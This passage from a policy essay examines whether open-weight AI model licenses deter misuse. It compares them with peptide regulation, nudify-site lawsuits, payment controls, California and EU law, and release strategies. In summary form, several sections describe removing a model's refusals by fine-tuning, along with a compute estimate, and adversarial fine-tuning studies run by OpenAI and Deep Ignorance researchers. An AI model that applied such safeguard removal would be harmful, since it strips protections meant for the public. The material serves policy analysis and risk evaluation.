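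Like peptide sellers, the websites had to advertise, so they were not hard to find, but their owners were harder to identify. City lawyers traced some of the owners by contacting companies the sites relied on for payments and other services, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. By March 2025 they could name ten defendants, including companies registered in Florida, New Mexico, the UK and Estonia, and individuals living in Estonia, Spain, Illinois and China.

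The city sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. To show that all ten defendants' businesses were unlawful, it cited California and federal laws on distributing intimate images without consent. It also cited laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material against the six defendants it accused of producing images of children as well as adults. It asked for $2,500 per violation and an order that would close the sites and require domain registrars, web hosts and payment companies to stop supporting them.

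In its complaint, the city blames open-source image models for making these websites possible, but it doesn't name a model or mention a license. Doing so would have gained the city little, since it was not a party to any agreement between a model's developer and a website's owner. A developer could have sued the same defendants once the city had identified them, but there is no sign that any did.

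The terms of use in the case are the websites' own. Several sites told users to get consent from the person in the photograph. According to the complaint, the sites accepted any image without checking, and one of them, Clothoff, promised to "undress any photo". Another suggested that customers use it instead of taking a woman on dates. The city's lawyers treated the consent rule much as the FDA treats "research use only", as a statement that the rest of the website contradicted.

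In May 2025, Briver, which had run two of the sites, became the first defendant to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating websites of this kind. Ten sites were by then offline or inaccessible from California, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits some domain registrars and registries with cooperating. By February 2026, a second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled, and the number of closed sites had risen to 11. The city expected to win by default against at least three companies and was still trying to serve papers on the defendant in China.

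This is the clearest success in any of the three cases, but some of the sites may still work outside California, and the two settlements did not require a court to rule on a contested claim. Owners can also move their services, as two of the defendants had already done in May 2024, when they shifted their "undress" feature to a new address and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same. Closing a website also does not affect the model files, which someone else can use to open another site.

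Chiu has since turned to app stores. In July 2026, his office sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Most of the apps called themselves "face-swapping" tools, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. The letters were demands from a city's lawyer, and no court had ordered the companies to act, although both headlines use the word "ordered".

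### Whether developers and hosts enforce licenses

In 2025 Henderson and Lemley found that no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. The only enforcement they knew of was that some accounts had been suspended. It still appears that no developer has sued over the terms of an open-weight model, and neither the Llama case nor the San Francisco case is a counterexample. Some enforcement may be unknown, since warning letters and private settlements may never become public.

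Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Meta knew the names and employers of two of ChatBIT's developers because Reuters had published them. The 25 applications that Lin and colleagues found using non-commercial models would have been even easier targets, because they operate openly and many of them collect money. A model's developer might hold back because it has lost no revenue, because the defendant is abroad, or because a court might rule the license unenforceable and so end its value as a warning.

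A polite message may achieve more than a lawsuit when the user broke the rules unintentionally. Some of the software projects described earlier corrected their licensing without being sued, but only after outside researchers noticed a conflict and wrote to them.

Hosts can act more directly, by deleting files. However, there seems to be no documented case of a host removing a model because a user had broken a use restriction in the developer's license. The moderation that Lin and colleagues describe at Hugging Face is based on the site's own content policy, which applies equally to Apache-licensed models and models with use restrictions. A host can apply that policy without deciding whether the developer's license is valid or whether the uploader agreed to it.

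## Who can be reached after release

A host that deletes a model stops new downloads from its own site but doesn't affect the copies people already have. The companies that supply, ship and process payments for a peptide seller have more control over continued use, because customers use up each vial and have to buy another.

### The two supply chains

A grey-market peptide usually starts as powder from a factory, often in China. It crosses a border, a seller takes payment through a website, and a carrier delivers it. At each step, an authority can question a company or open a package.

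| Step | Vial | Model file |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A factory makes every batch | The developer trains the model once, and copies cost almost nothing |
| Delivery | Every order travels by mail or freight | One download, from any site that has a copy |
| Payment | Every order needs a card, a bank or cryptocurrency | The weights are usually free |
| Continued use | The customer has to reorder | The same copy keeps working offline |
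| Selling to others | The seller needs stock, a website and payments | An app needs hosting and usually payments, but no stock |

Blocking a fraction of deliveries restricts goods that must be reordered more than model weights, which a user needs to download only once. Suppose customs officers stop one package in ten. A customer who needs 12 deliveries a year has only about a 28% chance of receiving them all (0.9 to the power of 12). If a host could block one model download in ten, nine people in ten would still get the model on their first attempt and never need the host again, and the tenth could try another site.

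### Stopping ingredients at the border

Since September 5, 2025, the FDA has allowed its staff to detain imported ingredients for GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, without examining them. Products are exempt if their manufacturer is on a "green list" of those whose plants appear to meet the agency's standards. The FDA's *Import Alert 66-80* (2026) requires manufacturers that want to join the list to supply evidence about their plants and quality controls. This may include test certificates for the last ten batches, a list of customers, and five years of complaints and recalls.

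The agency had checked 48 manufacturing sites and found 21% noncompliant because their records showed problems or they did not send them in time. Some sites had registered with the FDA, offered ingredients for import, refused to provide records and then deregistered, all within a short period.

Under the alert, an FDA officer can detain a drum of semaglutide because of where it came from, without first collecting the importer's advertising, so the FDA largely avoids arguing about intended use. The law firm Sheppard, in *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine*, sees the list as narrowing the choice of suppliers.

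The evidence of the list's effect is mixed. *Prescription Drug Freight Fraud, June 2026 report* (Partnership for Safe Medicines, 2026) compares semaglutide and tirzepatide imports before the list with those in March and April 2026. Openly declared shipments of raw ingredients from facilities the Partnership considers illegitimate, mostly because they are not registered with the FDA, fell from 25 to 4. But illegitimate shipments of all kinds rose from 71 to 86, while total shipments grew from 474 to 837, so the illegitimate share fell from 15% to about 10%. The Partnership suspects that some importers now describe raw ingredients as finished drugs or use a vague customs category. If so, the list has changed how importers declare their shipments more than what they ship.

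Shipments also differ greatly in size, which a count does not show. Two of the shipments the Partnership calls illegitimate contained 204 and 214 kilograms of tirzepatide, enough for millions of doses, and the FDA released both. Either this was a serious failure at the border, or the Partnership misclassified a supplier to a large drug company.

Importers have other ways around the checks. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Prescription Drug Freight Fraud Report* (2026) covers the six months from September 2025. It found that 19% of 1,416 shipments declared as antibiotics contained something else, according to a separate set of import records. One tirzepatide shipment listed a Marriott hotel as its manufacturer.

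The alert doesn't cover healing peptides such as BPC-157, though officials can refuse them on other grounds. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fishy Peptide Freight* (2026) counted 127 declared shipments in a general peptide category in the first quarter of 2026. Fifty came from manufacturers the group considers illegitimate, and officials refused ten of those. The group also assumes that 11 shipments of retatrutide from China were for the black market. That assumption may be too strong, because the FDA's green list includes a Chinese source of retatrutide and some shipments could have been for clinical trials.

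None of these figures include smuggling. In Cincinnati, customs officers intercepted about 5,000 packages of weight-loss peptides from China. WHIO-TV reported that the officers had stopped more than 300 of the larger cartons used to hide the packages. According to the Partnership for Safe Medicines, the smugglers had already labeled the small packages for individual US recipients.

A manufacturer on the list can also put its name on drugs made by one that isn't. The FDA's *Harbin Jixianglong Biotech Co., Ltd* (2026) concerns a Chinese company that joined the list on its first day. Harbin bought semaglutide from other companies, at least one of them not on the list, put its own name and new manufacturing dates on the containers, and sent the drug to the US. FDA inspectors discovered this at the plant in November 2025, and Harbin began a recall the following February. Harbin also proposed marking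 the certificates for products still in development "Only for R&D use purpose". The FDA replied that the quantities Harbin had shipped were inconsistent with research.

Harbin's relabeling resembles re-uploading a model under a different license, since in both cases the new label hides the product's origin. But the FDA knew Harbin's address and could inspect its records, while a person who re-uploads a model may be known only by a username.

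### Cutting off payments

Peptide websites also need a way to take payments. Stripe's *Why some businesses aren't allowed* explains that Stripe has to follow card networks' and banks' rules about which businesses they will accept. A seller can therefore lose its card payments even if no court has ruled on its label.

Card networks appear to be using this power. G2 Risk Solutions' *Card Brands are Cracking Down on Problematic Peptide Merchants* describes increased penalties connected with sellers of semaglutide and tirzepatide. The company is a weak source because it sells screening services to payment firms, but its method of identifying suspicious sellers is sensible. It looks for sellers that offer a few dozen products to consumers, since real research suppliers typically offer thousands of chemicals and sell only to businesses and universities.

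Many sellers have turned to cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that peptide sellers received $32 million in digital assets in the first quarter of 2026, up 700% from a year earlier. Pressure from banks probably contributed, but demand for peptides was growing too, so the increase doesn't measure how many sellers lost their card accounts.

Better evidence comes from an older campaign against online sellers of counterfeit drugs and software. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years, placing orders and recording which bank accounts received the money. Brand owners had complained to card networks about some of these accounts. When an account was no longer used, the researchers recorded what happened to their next order from the same sales network.

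| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank, same or another account | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful order | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove the drug sellers to new banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking payments. Software sellers fared worse, although there were only 16 cases. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a campaign that targeted every software network and each new account. One participant in an underground forum wrote that all the software networks had closed.

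Changing banks was expensive even for sellers that stayed in business. Banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue in case customers demand refunds, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, so suspending addresses is a poor means of control unless someone keeps suspending the replacements.

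Some sellers adapted by disguising drug sales as cosmetics or groceries in the card records. Others demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products. They kept their bank accounts and went on selling counterfeits of other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

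### Control points for models

A model repository host can delete a file quickly, but other sites often have copies, as happened with many uncensored models. Deletion is most useful soon after release, before many people have downloaded the file, and for models that few people have copied.

Cloud companies have more influence when a model is too large for an ordinary computer, because most users may then depend on a company that can refuse to serve them, even if the weights are free to everyone. Cooley distinguishes between companies that run a model themselves and those that use a "managed inference provider", which runs it for them. Such a provider can monitor requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

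Users' dependence on cloud providers has limits. A user whom one provider rejects can look for another with looser rules, or rent a bare machine from a cloud company that doesn't inspect what customers run. Compressed copies and smaller models such as Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop. For these models, a cloud company controls only the users who choose its service for convenience.

App stores can remove phone apps, as San Francisco's city attorney asked Apple and Google to do with face-swapping apps. They do not control websites or the programs people install on desktop computers.

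A website that sells fake nudes needs to accept payments, just as a peptide shop does. The counterfeit-software campaign suggests that cutting off payments to such sites works best when someone tracks every seller that moves to a new bank. But a teenager with a free model, or a criminal who uses one to write scam emails, has no merchant account tied to their use of the model.

These control points therefore work mainly on businesses that offer a model to others. They also work without the developer's license.

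A license could become more useful if hosts and payment companies agreed to act on it. Brand owners could get banks to act on their complaints without first winning a lawsuit because card networks could fine banks that ignored them. A model host could similarly promise to investigate developers' reports that someone has removed their license or built a forbidden service. Developers would still have to send the reports, and hosts would need a way to reject mistaken ones.

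### Why companies comply without a lawsuit

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most model terms are enforceable, but they still expect the terms to influence corporate users. A company may obey a term to avoid a long and expensive case that it would probably win. They also report seeing AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

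Legal review makes that caution routine. Cooley tells companies to confirm that a license permits their planned use before they deploy a model, and to check the licensing history of weights they got through an intermediary. A bank following this advice would question an MIT-licensed copy of Llama that a hobbyist might accept without checking. Cooley also warns that companies running models themselves may not have a provider that has promised to cover legal claims over the output, which gives them another reason to be careful.

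Other contracts can give more force to a license that may not be enforceable on its own. Investors and large customers often ask a software company to promise that it has the rights to everything it uses. If the promise is false, they may have a good claim against the company even if the model's developer does not. They also have money at stake and know whom to sue. An insurer might ask about the same rights before covering the company, or dispute a later claim if the company had concealed a known breach of the license.

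Compliance can be easy to check, as it is with Llama's user limit. A social network with 900 million monthly users just before Meta released a Llama model would need a separate license, because the limit is 700 million. The network's lawyers could easily tell that it was over the limit, and it probably publishes its user numbers for investors. Meta would also be likely to notice if a rival that size built a product on Llama.

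Meta's refusal to license the multimodal Llama 4 models in the European Union is similarly easy to apply to a company. A software firm based in Munich can't plausibly deny its location, and its customers may ask which model it uses. Choosing another model will often be easier than arguing about the exclusion. The license also excludes a student in Munich who downloads a copy from an unofficial page, but the student has no customers, investors or legal department to worry about.

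These examples are easy cases because they concern size and location, which a company's lawyers can readily check. It is harder for them to tell whether an employee is using a model to harass someone. The company can still forbid harassment, keep records and dismiss an offender, so corporate compliance probably extends to some safety terms, but less reliably.

### A calculation with invented numbers

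The difference between a company and an anonymous user is easier to see in a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the developer discovers a violation, identifies the user and takes action. Let *F* be the cost to the user of any such dispute, including lawyers and replacing the model. If a court enforces the license, which happens with probability *q*, the user pays a further amount *D*. Then

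expected penalty = *p* × (*F* + *q* × *D*).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Large company | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery and action (*p*) | 20% | 0.001% |
| Cost of any dispute (*F*) | $4 million | $5,000 |
| Chance that a court enforces the license (*q*) | 25% | 25% |
| Further cost if it does (*D*) | $20 million | $20,000 |
| **Expected penalty** | **$1.8 million** | **$0.10** |
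| Gain from breaking the license | $500,000 | $500 |

The company should comply, because violating the license would gain it $500,000 at an expected cost of $1.8 million. It should comply even if it is certain to win in court, because the dispute alone has an expected cost of $800,000 (20% of $4 million). A license can therefore influence a company even if a court would not enforce it.

The anonymous user's expected penalty is almost zero. For it to equal the $500 gain, the chance of discovery and action would have to rise 5,000-fold, from 0.001% to 5%. If that chance stayed the same, the penalty would have to total $50 million, which few individuals could pay.

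The company's result is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the model runs only on internal systems and the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty falls to $450,000 and breaking the license becomes slightly profitable. The calculation also leaves out conscience and reputation, which may matter more to many people in both groups than the developer's threats.

### Whether labels set norms

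Supporters of use restrictions can argue that labels work mainly by telling people what is acceptable. A start-up that reads a ban on impersonation may drop a voice-cloning feature it had not thought through. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers can also forbid harmful uses that lawmakers may be unable to ban, such as some hate speech protected by the First Amendment.

A license can also give a host grounds for removing a model. A host can check whether an uploader has deleted the original license much more easily than it can judge whether a modified model is dangerous. Hosts that want to remove a model might welcome a simple reason, even if their own policies already allow removal.

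Henderson and Lemley reply that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms of service. They also worry that such terms create a false sense of security. When a US agency asked in 2024 how open models affect fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. An official who accepted that answer without question might see less need for a law.

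Labels can reach the many people who are careless or undecided, like the software developers who corrected their licenses once they heard of a conflict. The objection that labels reach only people already inclined to comply is therefore too strong, though it seems right about committed criminals. A label's value depends largely on how much of the harm careless and undecided people cause. Their share could be substantial for workplace misuse but is probably small for planned fraud.

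### Where the comparison with drugs fails

People who inject an unapproved peptide mostly risk their own health, so they have a selfish reason to listen to warnings or pay for a better source. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate puts the classmate at risk, so warnings about the product give the maker little reason to stop.

A model license that deters only casual users may protect few victims if determined users cause most of the harm, whereas a drug ban that deters only casual buyers still protects those buyers.

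For the worst kinds of misuse, such as building a weapon, one success may be enough. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model this way, each with an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. If a label persuaded 40 of them to give up, the chance would still be 95.4%. These numbers are invented too, and a label that deterred some people would make more difference if there were far fewer attempts. The argument doesn't apply to scams or fake nudes, where preventing 40% of cases would spare many victims.

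Drug law also has a public enforcer. The government can prosecute a peptide seller, as it did Kawa, whether or not a drug company complains. A use restriction normally depends on the developer to enforce it, and the developer has little commercial reason to pursue someone who harms a third party. The victim usually cannot make the developer sue.

A developer can leave its license unenforced without telling anyone. Public agencies also choose whom to pursue, but HHS had to announce publicly that it does not plan to act against pharmacies that make the six popular peptides, and Congress can question the officials responsible.

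## Rules that do not depend on the label

The doctor in the voice-cloning example had a stronger claim under state law than anyone had under the license. Lawmakers have been extending that kind of protection, most quickly for fake nudes, and some have put duties on the companies that publish or host models. Developers can also limit misuse before release by choosing who receives a model and what it learns.

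### Laws against the harmful act

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act in May 2025. Almost every state also has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP (2026), an association for privacy professionals. A prosecutor using these laws does not have to show which model produced an image, who owns the weights or whether the user ever accepted a license.

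Since May 19, 2026, after a year to prepare, websites and apps that host users' material have had to let people report nonconsensual intimate images. They must remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a site that ignored 100 could owe about $5.3 million.

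The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform duties. It has opened a website for complaints (FTC announcement, 2026) and warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In its template letter, the FTC (2026) told the sites that it had not formally determined that they broke the law. One failure it raised was the lack of a way to request removal of images on the site. A site could fix that and still make fake nudes for customers to download, whereas San Francisco's *Sol Ecom* suit targeted the business itself.

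James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, got 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes involved both real and AI-generated images, as well as threats of violence to many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting one fake nude.

The main objection to these laws is that they apply after the harm is done. An image can spread widely in 48 hours, and investigators still have to identify whoever posted it. The federal ban also covers only publishing, so it does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that platforms would delete lawful material because checking each request costs more than complying with it.

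Minnesota has tried to ban the tool, with a law against "nudification" technology. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudify apps or for xAI, but thinks the company has a good case because the law is "ridiculously overbroad". As with effect-based drug laws, a definition broad enough to cover every harmful product may also cover lawful ones.

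California has concentrated on regulating conduct. In September 2026, it updated its civil and criminal laws on impersonation and the use of a person's likeness to address deepfakes, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to verify their customers' identities and check what they send them.

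The gene synthesis law is an example of a control outside the model. Someone who used AI to plan a dangerous virus would still need the physical material, and the supplier's duties are the same whether the customer learned from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. However, the customer may find a supplier in a place without such a law. Many other harms, such as scam emails, require no special material, so there is no equivalent supplier to regulate.

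### California's rule on licenses

California has also tried to regulate through the license itself. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on August 2, 2026. The Act requires developers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, to help people recognize them as AI-generated, but it does not forbid harmful uses. The disclosure identifies the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation.

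In August the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. TechInformed puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day of breach counted separately. A developer that licensed its system had to require the licensee, by contract, to keep the disclosure working. According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a developer that knew a licensee had disabled the disclosure had to "revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering the licensee’s action", and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

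That rule lasted less than two months. While legislators were considering an amendment, SB 1000, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked them to drop compulsory revocation. GitHub argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that people can build on shared code without worrying that the owner will withdraw it. The coalition preferred the EU's approach, under which, GitHub said, it is enough to tell later users about good documentation practice.

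Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, answered for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that supports free software. He made three arguments:

- The MIT license lets people who redistribute software add terms, so a developer could release a model under MIT with an extra term that satisfied California.
- The GPL, the best-known family of copyleft licenses, already ends when somebody violates it. It also tells anyone who can't satisfy both the license and another legal duty to stop distributing the work.
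- None of the widely used generative AI systems is free software, so the conflict was hypothetical.

Kühn's third argument is the weakest. Black Forest Labs had published an image model, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0. That granted an irrevocable license to the weights, even if a purist might not call the model free software without its training data. His first argument works for new releases, but their license is then no longer the standard one. It doesn't help with copies that people already hold under plain MIT or Apache terms.

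The bill had no registered opponents when it reached an Assembly committee in June, but TechNet, an industry group, made its support conditional on changes. It raised the more practical objection that the draft put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

The critics got much of what they wanted. Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure that replaced compulsory revocation:

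1. A developer that licenses its system must notify the licensee of its duties under the Act.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours either to end the licensee's authorization or to send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or to stop using it and offering it to others. This includes any copy or modified version. The licensee must report to the developer what it did.
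4. If the licensee sends no report, or reports that it took neither step, the developer must report it to the California Attorney General.

The new law also removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now applies, with some exemptions, to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

### What revocation could do to a downloaded copy

Revoking a license can change the legal position of a person who has downloaded the weights, but it does not disable their copy. The legal change only matters if someone can find that person.

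Suppose an animation studio in Los Angeles downloads an image model, removes the hidden disclosure and sells the result as an app. Once the developer learns of the app, it has 72 hours to end the studio's authorization or send a notice. If it sends the notice at the end of that period, the studio has another 96 hours to restore the disclosure, which brings the total to a week. The studio will probably comply, because it has customers and an address. If it ignores the notice, its name goes to the Attorney General.

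This has one advantage over the ordinary use restrictions in the licenses discussed earlier, where the only party likely to act was a developer with little reason to sue. Here the developer mostly has to pass on information, and a public official can take over. The August version provided for that last step more directly by letting public enforcers ask a court to stop a licensee that carried on after revocation.

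If the person who strips out the disclosure is known only by a username on a file-sharing site, the developer has no identifiable licensee and the procedure never starts. Morrison Foerster also notes that developers have no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees do. That spares small developers a task they could not carry out, but it gives all developers a reason not to check for violations. It is unclear how the procedure would treat someone who got the modified model from the studio and never dealt with the developer.

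The Act requires a disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only to the extent technically feasible. This also poses a technical problem, because the disclosure, like some watermarks, may depend on the software that people choose to run the weights. Nobody has tested the feasibility clause, and a court could decide that it excuses open-weight developers from most of the requirement or that they must at least build in the best disclosure available.

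The rule for hosts may matter more than the one for licenses, because it applies without anyone's agreement. From January 1, 2027, a website that lets Californians download a generative AI system's weights or source code must not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. Because SB 1000 brought small developers under the disclosure rules, the hosts' duty presumably covers hobbyists' models too. The objection is that a site with millions of models can't inspect them all. It might block more than the law requires, or avoid learning about violations it would then have to act on.

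### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of which uses their licenses forbid. A developer must prepare technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties but not the last two.

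The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Even under an open license, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Whether a developer gets the exemption for ordinary models depends partly on its license. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that people must be free to use, modify and distribute the model. It ruled out licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that impose limits based on the number of users. That excludes Llama's license. The Commission allowed some narrow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public, if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.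 A specific ban on weapons development would probably qualify, but a broad ban on anything that might "disparage" somebody seems much harder to defend.

EU law therefore gives developers a reason to drop commercial restrictions and narrow their safety terms, but only a mild one, because the exemption saves only paperwork. There is no evidence that the exemption caused Google or Meta to switch to Apache 2.0.

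The bigger question is how many open models the serious duties reach. A common estimate of training effort is

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly a quarter of the threshold, although such a model might run on a good laptop.

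Modified models are even further from being covered. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is 9 × 10²³ calculations. By the same formula, removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations. That is 50,000 times less than the threshold, so the person who did it would have no duties under this rule, even though they had made the model more dangerous.

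Chae and colleagues make a similar point about the gap that such thresholds leave. California's law requiring frontier developers to disclose safety risks sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models people download fall below both thresholds. Training compute is also a rough proxy for danger, since smaller models keep getting better.

For the models it reaches, the EU approach avoids two of a license's weaknesses. It applies before release, when the developer can still change the model, and it has a public enforcer. But an EU regulator has limited power over a developer with no business in Europe, and nobody can recall the weights if the tests miss something.

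### Choosing who gets the weights

Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, then larger ones, and the full model in November. Each stage gave the company and outside researchers some months to look for misuse before the next release. The delay is useful only while comparable models are unavailable elsewhere, and releasing the full model is still irreversible.

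Vetted access means giving the weights only to people the developer has checked. Meta tried this with the first Llama in February 2023 by requiring researchers to apply for a copy. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

Sharing weights only with approved recipients becomes riskier as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. Sharing weights with a handful of testing laboratories may be reasonable, but a program large enough to replace open release would almost certainly result in a leak.

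A developer can avoid leaks by keeping the weights on its own servers and vetting the people who use them there. Like the six-peptide policy, this gives legitimate users a supervised source. But they lose much of what they want from open weights, including privacy and the freedom to change the model.

*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, tries to combine these ideas. It recommends that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a "safety case", a set of precise claims about the model, each supported by evidence and an argument.

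In 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers then fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level. OpenAI released the weights that August. This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it accounts for users removing the refusals. But the result depends on the researchers being at least as good at this fine-tuning as later attackers, who can keep trying for years.

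The main objection is that one careful developer can't bind the others. As the Centre for Future Generations points out, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and flagged a potentially high risk that it would help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on combined capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check. The think tank also found that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

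### Leaving dangerous material out of training

When developers remove dangerous material before training, the model never learns it, so an attacker has less to uncover than in a finished model that was taught to refuse requests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine may recover much of what the developer left out.

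Hacking ability seems harder to remove. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took material on cyberattacks out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

Without the filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than the old one. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

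The 9.5-point fall can matter more than it seems because it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Suppose an attack needed five steps, each as hard as a typical test task, and the model got only one attempt at each. It would complete all five about 61% of the time without the filtering (0.905 to the power of 5) and about 35% of the time with it. The predecessor would succeed about 0.4% of the time. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, so the filtering's true benefit is probably smaller.

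Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking because making a pathogen requires specialized facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a filter can find many of them. Hacking draws on a general understanding of how software works and fails, which a developer selling a coding model wants to keep. Stronger filtering would also make these models less useful to people who use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Each developer also decides what to remove, so an attacker can choose a model whose developer removed nothing.

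### The case for unrestricted release

All of these measures have drawbacks, and some people make a serious argument that developers should instead publish models under permissive licenses and leave misuse to the criminal law.

Part of the value of open weights is economic. The Centre for Future Generations, which does not favor unrestricted release, cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. It also reports that GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. The think tank acknowledges that none of these figures measures the value of open weights. They still make it likely that the value is large.

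Open weights also let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. A university can test whether a model gives worse medical answers about women, publish the result and let others repeat the test on the same file. The developer of a closed model can change the system or close the researchers' account. Open release also gives businesses and governments an alternative to a few American companies. Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to become independent in AI.

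Restrictive terms reduce these benefits, even when nobody enforces them. Chae and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects licenses that discriminate against a field of activity. A model whose license forbids certain uses is therefore not open source by that definition, and projects that accept only open-source components can't include it. A security instructor who wants students to study a harmless piece of malware has to guess whether a ban on "malicious code" covers the lesson.

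*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics of open weights should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It finds that most studies of misuse had not done this. For example, withholding weights does not prevent a scam email that the scammer could also write with a closed chatbot or by hand.

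The US federal government has mostly favored the open release of model weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. As of December 2026, no federal law appears to restrict the publication of model weights in general.

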